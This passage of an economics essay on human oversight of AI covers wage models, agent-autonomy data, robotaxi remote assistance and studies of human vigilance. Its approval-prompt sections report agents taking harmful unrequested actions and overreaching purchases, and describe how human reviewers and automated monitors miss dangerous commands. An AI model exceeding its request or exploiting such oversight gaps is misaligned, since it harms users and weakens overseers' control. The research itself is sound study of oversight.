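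In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question its assumption about computing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. They also cite an analysis of computer vision estimating that, for tasks machines could already do, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

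But their own figures make this less reassuring. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language model training as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, and more efficient hardware added a further 45-fold gain. Together, these gains amount to nearly a fivefold improvement each year. The cost of running a language model may fall at a different rate from the cost of training one, but assuming it halves every year looks cautious.

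Thompson and colleagues have two other objections that seem stronger. First, Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, whereas today's workers already have partial automation and could lose from going further. Second, even unlimited computing may not replace work that people value because a human does it, such as professional sport. A doctor's signature on a diagnosis might be work of this kind if a patient or a court insists that a person be answerable for it. Her pay would then depend more on that insistence than on her skill at finding tumours.

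### Coordinators who keep their jobs and lose their pay

People can also keep doing a job while its pay falls, as a model by three Google DeepMind researchers shows. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) starts with an imaginary economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are bad at coding and writing but help their colleagues work together. Pay is measured in units of the cost of running one copy of an AI agent. Before AI arrives, the coordinators earn 2.41, almost ten times the 0.25 they would get by staying out of production.

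Then firms gain access to an AI that is about as good as the average person working alone, both at the tasks and at coordinating. All fourteen people keep their jobs, because teams that combine different human skills still outperform the AI. But firms can make unlimited copies of the AI, and the extra output lowers the price of what the human teams sell, so the coordinators' pay falls to 1.30.

Next, suppose the AI becomes better than any person at coding and writing but no better at coordinating. The coordinators move to firms full of AI agents and earn 0.48. That is more than the 0.39 coders and writers now get, but a fifth of what coordinators earned at the start. Some coordinators lose their jobs, but only if the AI coordinates so well that output per copy keeps rising as the firm grows.

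Coordinating is the nearest thing in the model to being in charge of a group of agents, though it isn't the same as checking. The numbers are illustrations, and Imas and colleagues say their scenarios aren't forecasts. In another of their examples, a coordinator's pay rises for a while, because AI makes firms larger and good coordination benefits larger firms more, and then falls as the AI improves further.

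Both models tie a person's pay to the rent on a machine. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a person with exactly the AI's abilities is worth one machine's rent to a firm, and she earns more only for the ways in which she is better. The models differ on how long the jobs last, but neither gives much reason to expect that keeping a human in charge will keep that human well paid.

### High pay attracts automation and other workers

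Firms have the most to gain from automating the jobs that cost them the most. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) examines jobs that pay a rent, meaning more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour, could earn $20 in another job, and could be replaced by a machine that costs $24 an hour. Automating her job saves her employer $3 an hour, but she loses $7 an hour, and the economy has replaced labor worth $20 an hour with a machine that costs $24.

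They find this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. Automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid, on average, about 35% more than their alternatives. The loss of this extra pay explains a fifth of the relative fall in pay among the groups most exposed to automation. The inefficiency of moving workers out of these jobs cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation.

Checking jobs are likely to carry such rents. When employers can't easily see whether someone is being careful, they sometimes pay more than they need to so that the worker has a good job to lose. Economists call this an efficiency wage, and it fits a checker whose mistakes may take years to surface. Licences can also raise pay above what people with similar ability earn elsewhere.

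Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude high pay for scarce skills from their definition of rent. If a radiologist earns a lot because few people can do her work, the rent argument doesn't apply, and replacing her with a cheaper machine would be efficient. This doesn't protect her job, because a firm compares her cost with the machine's, whatever the reason for her pay. A licence is better protection, because it can raise her pay and also forbid firms from replacing her with a machine. Firms would then have a reason to automate all the work except her signature.

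Displaced workers add to the pressure because they compete for the tasks that remain. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a group's base wage is

(y × Γ ÷ ℓ)^(1/λ)

where y is total output, Γ is the group's share of the tasks, ℓ is the number of people in the group, and λ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A λ below 1 means that tasks are complements, which is the situation where scarce oversight should be valuable.

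If checkers are one of these groups and λ is 0.5, their pay quadruples when output doubles and nothing else changes. But if the number of checkers rises by 50%, their pay falls by 56%. In the full model the fall would be smaller, because checkers would regain some tasks as their pay fell. Even so, a low λ makes checkers' pay fall quickly when they are plentiful, while optimists about oversight tend to mention only that it makes oversight valuable when checkers are scarce.

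Automation can increase competition among experts even where newcomers can't enter the field. In the British trial of AI triage, the software classified about a fifth of the chest X-rays as normal. If hospitals no longer had people read those, the radiologists who used to read them could compete for the other four-fifths without retraining. The number of radiologists competing for that work would fall only as people retired or moved to other kinds of scan.

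### Someone else may collect the gain

Even if oversight becomes scarce and valuable, and people keep doing it, the people who check the work may not get the money. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect buyers to pay a premium for a guarantee, and they say the premium goes to the "entity (human or firm)" that stakes its reputation and balance sheet on the result. They expect software companies to compete by selling insured outcomes.

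An individual can't easily bear this liability alone. Suppose a radiologist checks 36,000 X-rays a year that software has called normal. At the British trial's miss rate, 90 of them would have a significant finding. If she misses half, and one in a hundred of those 45 misses leads to a $500,000 payment, the expected cost is roughly $225,000 a year. Medicare would pay about $305,000 for the same work. Real claims may well be rarer, but a single bad year could still ruin her. An employer or insurer can spread the risk over hundreds of radiologists, but will want to be paid for doing so.

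The employer also tends to own the records of an overseer's corrections, so it benefits from the codifier's curse at her expense. And if only a few firms can afford to insure the work, as Catalini, Hui and Wu expect, she has few employers to choose from. Early evidence on AI in general also suggests that workers receive little of the gain. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that only 3–7% of the time workers saved with chatbots showed up in their pay, although that was before the spread of AI agents.

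Competition between employers is the best reason to expect otherwise. If our radiologist caught 60% of the misses instead of 50%, she would save her insurer about $45,000 a year, and rival firms should be willing to bid up to that amount for her. But they would have to know she was better. She would have only about one fewer claim every eleven years than an average colleague, so claims records would hardly ever reveal the difference. Testing both on a few hundred scans with known answers would probably reveal it much sooner. Unless firms run such tests, they are likely to pay for the licence, which every radiologist has, and good checkers will earn little more than careless ones.

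A licence held by a named person strengthens her bargaining position, since the firm can't sell the result without her. It helps the people working under her less. One senior person could sign for work that several lower-paid staff have checked, and the pay premium would then go to her.

### Where the two cases part

Most of these models could be right at the same time, because they describe different conditions. The two cases lead to different expectations about which conditions hold, and that is an empirical question.

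| Question | If oversight becomes scarce and well paid | If oversight is automated or poorly paid |
|---|---|---|
| What decides which work keeps a human? | Failure cost: buyers keep people where mistakes are expensive, even as machines improve | The cost of replacing the person, or who bears the loss, with failure cost making little difference |
| Do people catch the machine's errors? | Often, including errors that a second machine would miss | Seldom, or mainly the errors a second machine would also catch |
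| Do rules keep people in place? | Rules require a qualified person who has time to look | Rules ask only for a name, or regulators relax them as machines improve |
| What has happened to pay? | Hourly pay rises for those who check, beyond what similar workers get | Jobs survive while pay stagnates, or employers keep the gain |

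## Whether current AI deployments divide work by the cost of failure

If human oversight depends on the consequences of failure, we would expect firms to let AI act alone where mistakes would do little harm and keep people closely involved where they would do serious harm. We can test this with AI agents, which are models that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as produce text.

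### What agents do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or looking up a record. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, rate each call from 1 to 10 for how much harm a mistake could do and for how independently the agent was acting. Claude also judged whether a person seemed to be involved.

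About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% were irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. When Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores, few groups scored high on both autonomy and risk. Calls to check whether a computer system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while calls to fetch patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4.

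This is roughly the pattern we would expect if work were divided by the cost of failure, though some of the scores look odd. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, which is too low if the money was real. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades went through. The 0.8% of actions rated irreversible include emails to customers, most of which would do little harm if they were wrong.

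One result doesn't fit a division of work by failure cost. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of the calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks aren't always costly to get wrong, since a hobbyist's compiler can fail without hurting anyone. But machines presumably make more mistakes on harder tasks, so, other things equal, a buyer who weighed p × q × L against the cost of checking should check those tasks more.

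Anthropic suggests two reasons why people may oversee agents less closely on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, support the second reason. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, although these figures don't measure how carefully they watched.

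The study has limits that could make its figures too high or too low. It covers one provider, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. When Anthropic checked a sample of Claude's labels by hand, it found that Claude sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was, so the company treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But the figures may also miss some human review, because a customer may check the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

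For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build AI agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in use or in a pilot. Among those systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The 74% may include systems that people test during development, so it probably overstates the share whose daily work people check.

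The interviews are better evidence about the role of failure cost than the percentages are. Teams said they released agents inside their own company first because errors do less damage there and someone is more likely to be available to oversee the agents. Where agents served outside customers, they typically assisted an expert who did the final check of the output.

The ten-step limit may have more to do with reliability. Small error rates compound, as in Kremer's model, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes fifty steps without an error only about 60% of the time, compared with 90% for ten. Stopping it every ten steps limits the damage from errors in any kind of work.

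Both studies are somewhat dated. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) described agents as acting with less human oversight than chatbots. Anthropic's February study cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By November, METR's estimate for the best public models was up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The ten-step limit has probably loosened since the survey, although Anthropic found that people gave agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

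### Fast errors, cheap checks and the order of steps

Software work makes up nearly half of the agents' actions in Anthropic's data, even though a bug in a bank's payment system, for example, could cost millions. But a test can show a software error within seconds, and a developer can usually restore the previous version. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the adoption of agents there.

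How quickly an error shows and whether it can be undone are partly measures of the cost of failure, because an error does less harm if someone can see it immediately or reverse it. The time or money needed to check the work is separate, because it can change who does the work even when the cost of failure stays the same.

In a model by Huang and colleagues, workers who face the same cost of failure can divide work with AI differently, depending on how quick they are at the task and how well they spot the AI's errors. In their example, the AI gets a task right 65% of the time and a worker gets it right 75% of the time. A worker who is quick at the task but poor at spotting the AI's errors does best to do it by hand. If she gets better at spotting errors, then past a certain point her best choice switches abruptly to handing the whole task to the AI and checking the result. A slow worker who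 is as poor at spotting errors as the first worker was initially does best to hand the task over without checking the result.

The order of steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, she checks only the report. The paper therefore treats checking as a fixed cost of the whole chain of steps.

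Suppose a worker needs ten minutes to check AI's work and eight minutes to fetch the data for a report by hand. She wouldn't hand over the fetching on its own, because checking it would take longer than doing it. But if AI already does the analysis and the draft, she will be checking the report anyway. Suppose AI gets both steps right 90% of the time and the fetching right 95% of the time, and she makes it start again whenever the report fails. Handing over the fetching too raises her expected checking time from 11.1 minutes to 11.7 but saves her eight minutes of work. So AI can take over a step that a person does better because it already does the steps next to it.

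The example depends on the final check catching errors from the earlier steps. A report built on the wrong data can look fine, and then the person checking it would have to trace the figures back to their source, which takes longer as the chain of steps grows. In the model, this extra effort is zero.

To test the idea, Demirer and his co-authors combined lists of the tasks in each occupation with records of what people used Claude for, and had a language model put the tasks in order. The steps done by AI were consecutive more often than chance would predict. Occupations whose AI-suitable steps were scattered used AI for a smaller share of them. AI was also more likely to do similar steps in occupations where it did the neighbouring steps. The order of tasks is only a model's estimate, and neighbouring tasks may be alike for reasons unrelated to checking. Still, all three results are consistent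 with the idea and make it plausible.

Chains could also explain why Anthropic saw less human involvement in complex tasks. If a person checks a compiler once, after an agent has taken hundreds of actions to build it, most of those actions will show no human involvement. The 67% figure measures how often people supervise a step, and is a much weaker measure of how often they check the finished work.

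### Driverless taxis

Alphabet's Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The cost of failure alone would not predict this, because a driving mistake can kill someone. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) put Waymo's fleet at 3,500 cars in June 2026, with more than 500,000 paid trips a week in 11 cities.

The cars are much safer than human drivers, according to Waymo's data. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveat that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

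Waymo could remove the driver because a human check would cost far more than the crashes it prevented. Transdev's *L2*, a transport contractor's advertisement for operators of self-driving vehicles, lists pay of $25 to $28 an hour. At $25 an hour and an average of 15 miles an hour, putting a person back in each car to take over when the software went wrong would cost $1.67 a mile. If a serious crash costs $10 million, three in 271 million miles come to an expected loss of 11 cents a mile. Even an operator who prevented every serious crash would cost fifteen times what they saved, and adding minor injuries wouldn't close the gap.

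The minder would be worth his pay only if the car had a serious crash at least once every six million miles. Human drivers have about one every five million miles. On these assumptions, a minder stops being worth his pay once the car is about as safe as an ordinary driver.

Waymo still uses people for some of the work. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet that then had 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride. Assistants don't watch the cars continuously. When the software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a request, and an assistant gives advice that the software can accept or reject. A separate American team deals with the emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

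This division of labour is close to the opposite of what we would expect if work were divided by the cost of failure. The machine makes the split-second decisions, where a mistake is most likely to kill, and people help in situations where the car can usually stop and wait. A remote assistant couldn't do much about an imminent crash, because a signal takes about 150 milliseconds to reach an assistant in the United States and 250 to reach one abroad, and the assistant still has to understand the scene and respond. The work is divided by how much time there is to act, because a person can only oversee a decision that leaves time for a second opinion.

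Remote assistants can also introduce errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Nobody outside the companies knows how often self-driving cars need help. Markey's office asked seven developers, and all refused to say. Koopman writes in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car arguably stops being fully autonomous for a few tens of seconds when it requests help. He may be right about the classification, but one assistant for 43 cars is still far fewer people than one driver per car.

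The ratio of workers to cars has also fallen a long way. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, cites a 2024 New York Times investigation that found 1.5 workers for every car at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress (2026), but have since loosened the rule. The Chinese company Pony.ai reached one for every 20 in early 2025 and was aiming for one for every 30 by year-end. These counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but they suggest that a company can expand its fleet quickly without hiring many more overseers.

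Failures that affect many cars at once may limit how few people can oversee a fleet. Fortune (2026) reports that when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up and some cars added to the congestion. If only 3% of 3,000 cars ask for help at once, 70 people would receive 90 requests. Caixin Global (2026) reports that nearly 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stalled in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, and that regulators stepped up their scrutiny. In KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, one of Pony.ai's assistants recalls spending several hours during another mass stop checking that each car was safe and calling the passengers still inside.

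The average ratio of assistants to cars understates how many assistants a fleet needs, because the cars tend to need help at the same time. A company that staffed for those peaks would pay many assistants to sit idle the rest of the time. One that didn't would save the money, but other road users would bear much of the burden of the delays.

### What robotaxis do to pay

Waymo requires its remote assistants to have a driver's licence and pass background checks, drug tests, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. About half of them work in the Philippines, with local licences. Millions of people could meet these requirements, so there's little reason to expect a large wage premium, even though the assistants work in a service where a failure can kill.

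Another oversight job at Waymo, operations controller, looks much scarcer. The advertisement lists a preference for at least 15 years of making real-time decisions in critical operations, and for experience in emergency services, aviation or autonomous vehicles. The company would need far fewer such people, and few applicants will have that background. Both jobs belong to the same service and guard against the same accidents, so the difference between them is expertise.

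*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2024 study that modelled the effect on the whole frontline workforce. Leah Kaplan and her co-authors estimated that replacing taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57–76% and shift pay in the remaining jobs upwards. For the group's total pay to stay the same, average pay would have to rise to 2.3–4.2 times its old level. Pay can shift upwards without anyone getting a raise if the jobs that disappear are the worst paid.

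Meanwhile the remaining drivers have to compete with robotaxis. Landymore's *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (2026) reports this complaint from a union in Atlanta, which has an obvious interest in the matter. Figures from Shenzhen give it some support. Pony.ai's robotaxis there took in a record 394 yuan each (about $58) in net revenue on one day in March 2026, which Gasgoo's *Has the Robotaxi Math Finally Been Solved?* (2026) puts at or above a local ride-hailing driver's daily earnings. This is how Restrepo's ceiling on pay would start to limit drivers' earnings, although Salvador notes that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in both China and the United States.

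### A company that brought people back

A bad reply in a customer-service chat rarely does much harm, so dividing work by the cost of failure would leave these chats to machines. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, which it said was the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

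Klarna seems to have returned to human agents more because errors in automated chats were slow to show than because any one error was expensive. The savings from automating a chat appear in the next month's accounts, but the harm from a poor chat may appear much later, when a customer who never complained takes out her next loan elsewhere. Klarna could therefore measure the savings long before the harm, and a small loss per chat could become large over millions of chats.

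The new jobs didn't seem to pay a premium for scarce judgement. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, compared the arrangement to Uber, with people working remotely and choosing their hours, and the company had students and people in rural areas in mind. This is only one company, and the explanation comes from its chief executive, but the case shows that a company can bring people back because machines do a job badly and still not pay them well.

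### The rule that fits best

Failure cost alone doesn't explain either case, since it would predict a driver in every taxi and software handling Klarna's chats. A better rule is that people stay where the loss they can still prevent is larger than the cost of their time. In a Waymo car that loss is small because the car seldom errs and a remote assistant would be too late to prevent a crash. In software development the loss may be large, but testing takes so little effort that people can leave the agent alone for long stretches and check its work at the end.

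Failure cost still matters in this calculation, V = p × q × L − c, because it determines how reliable a machine must be before a firm can remove the person, and so how much evidence the firm needs first. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a company needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, so it could cover that distance in under a month. The five British hospital sites in the chest X-ray trial would need about seven years to collect the 90,000 error-free "normal" scans required to meet the X-ray threshold, and it can take a year or more to learn each scan's true result.

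People should therefore keep their role longest where failures do serious damage, cases are few and outcomes take a long time to become clear. Much of medicine, structural engineering and corporate strategy fits this description. But a firm that doesn't bear the loss from a failure may remove people much sooner, and where errors take years to surface, the harm could go unnoticed for a long time.

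## How well people oversee machines

A firm that keeps a person in charge to prevent losses assumes that she will notice when something goes wrong. Psychologists doubted this long before AI did office work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where a control system ran the process while an operator watched, ready to take over if it failed. Bainbridge argued that engineers automated whatever they could and left operators the rest, much of which was watching for failures that rarely happened.

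### Watching for rare failures

According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop checking a control system closely when it has run well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge calls checking those decisions "an impossible task", since the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular one is right.

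Taking over from a machine is no easier than watching it. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching has to step in without that feel, probably while the process is behaving strangely.

Bainbridge also noticed that operators whose work had shrunk to monitoring insisted on keeping their high wages, as the last symbol of a status that the job no longer justified. High pay for overseers can outlast the skill that earned it, so it isn't proof that their oversight works.

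The half-hour limit comes from work in the 1940s by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a simulated radar display for occasional signals. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though researchers still disagree about its cause. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, watchers may become worse at telling a target from everything else, or they may start to require stronger evidence before responding.

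When errors are rare, it can be reasonable for a checker to want stronger evidence that an item is bad. Suppose 80% of bad items and 5% of good ones look odd to her. If the machine gets 2% of items wrong, about a quarter of the odd-looking items are bad. If it gets 0.02% wrong, only about one in 300 is. Where failure is costly, she should still look into each odd-looking item, but after a few hundred false alarms she may well stop doing so.

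The earlier arithmetic on the value of a check kept q, the chance that the checker catches an error, at 50% while the machine's error rate p fell. If a more reliable machine makes its checkers less alert, the check loses value faster than p falls. A hundredfold fall in p would cut the check's value before costs by a factor of 100 if q stayed at 50%, and by a factor of 500 if q fell to 10%.

### A test of approval prompts

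Coding agents have given many programmers a version of the job Bainbridge described. The agent asks permission to run a command, and the programmer allows or refuses it, often dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares these prompts with "auto mode", in which software reviews each command instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused the command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

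People did even worse on the commands that auto mode missed. They caught only 6 of those 116, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. In the experiments with synthetic legal evidence, people's mistakes differed a good deal from the models', but here the commands that got past the software seem to have been harder for people too.

A five-second approval costs about 8 cents at $60 an hour. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. At the testers' overall catch rate, asking a person is worthwhile only if a dangerous command does more than about $600 of damage on average. At their catch rate late in a session, the threshold is about $1,700. If auto mode has already checked the command, the person stops only 6 of every 1,053 dangerous commands, and the threshold is nearly $15,000.

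People may well be more careful at work than they were in this test. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command threatened nothing of theirs. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying its decision to make auto mode the default. The comparison counts only missed dangers, so software that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

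Data from real sessions are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

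The developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's own, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. That advice makes sense only if people check a few important changes more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

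### Why people question plans and wave commands through

People seem to look harder at some decisions than others. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests for a single permission but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Neither figure measures accuracy. Most single commands are harmless, so 3% could be about right, and a user might reject a good plan because she has changed her mind. Still, the high rejection rate for plans suggests that users read them.

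A plan describes what the agent is going to do, whereas an approval prompt often shows only a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agent incidents and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

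Plain descriptions of what a machine is about to do may help overseers a good deal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in ordinary language, including any amount or recipient. The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test. The wording can't account for the whole difference, because a session with 18 actions, seven of them unwanted, gives people no time to get bored or start trusting the assistant.

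Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt, and 114 of the 140 rules required a prompt. People in this group then approved 67% of the overreach they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random. People in every group, including the one that blocked the least, reported feeling highly in control.

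A reviewer with limited attention may catch more dangerous actions if she is sent fewer actions to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and in the model the safest policy sends her fewer actions than it could. For example, if an agent takes 100 actions, five of them dangerous, a reviewer who sees all 100 and catches 14% of the dangerous ones stops 0.7 on average. If software instead sends her the ten most suspicious actions, four of them dangerous, and she catches 60% of those, she stops 2.4 on average. The paper's result comes from a simulation, and the paper includes no experiment on real reviewers.

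Companies seem to be moving in this direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that let people review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action, or see which steps are irreversible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks, tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often as they tire, and not letting people give approvals they benefit from. These measures would probably raise q, but they also raise c because they take staff time.

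### Errors in finished work

People have more information when they check finished work than when they see only a prompt, but they still miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code sometimes contained an error that the supplied tests didn't detect, and the programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

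Expertise made a large difference. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

The programmers were more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the tests had failed on the task just before, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit Bainbridge's point that people stop checking a system that works.

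Results like these support paying more for expertise when errors are frequent enough to justify the cost. Suppose that 2% of an agent's changes contain a hidden error that would cost $10,000. Before subtracting the reviewer's pay, a beginner's check of one change would be worth about $33 and an advanced programmer's about $114. The advanced programmer's check would take eleven minutes, which costs $22 at $120 an hour, so it would be well worth paying for. If the agent improved until only 0.2% of its changes contained such an error, the same check would be worth about $11, half of what it costs.

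### When the person has the last word

A person who can't tell good machine output from bad may do harm by overruling it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

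The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. People had the final say in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. In one set of experiments that they cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

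Those experiments used old AI, but if the pattern still holds, it is bad news for overseers, because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

The experiments may have understated what people can do, however. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when people got this feedback, and to do worse when they didn't. The evidence is tentative, because none of the studies deliberately varied feedback. But many real overseers, including radiologists, also get little feedback or get it very late.

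Some people may also be much better at working with AI than others. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked 42 people to forecast real events using a language model. Nine argued with the model and matched or slightly beat the strongest models. Another nine used it to confirm what they already thought and did worse than people with no AI at all. Curiosity and the ability to see other perspectives distinguished these groups better than general intelligence did. This was a small pilot study, but if the result holds up, good overseers would be scarce and hard to recognise from their qualifications.

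### Doctors who check an AI's advice

Doctors have much more training than the people in most of these experiments. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, too small a gap to rule out chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could see its advice often failed to use it.

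Doctors can also trust the advice too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six cases. Half had access to correct suggestions, and the other half to suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The group with the flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the other group. Every physician could consult AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. About 70% of the participants chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician.

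*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The very experienced group was therefore more than twice as accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which is a problem for anyone who expects to be paid for checking difficult work.

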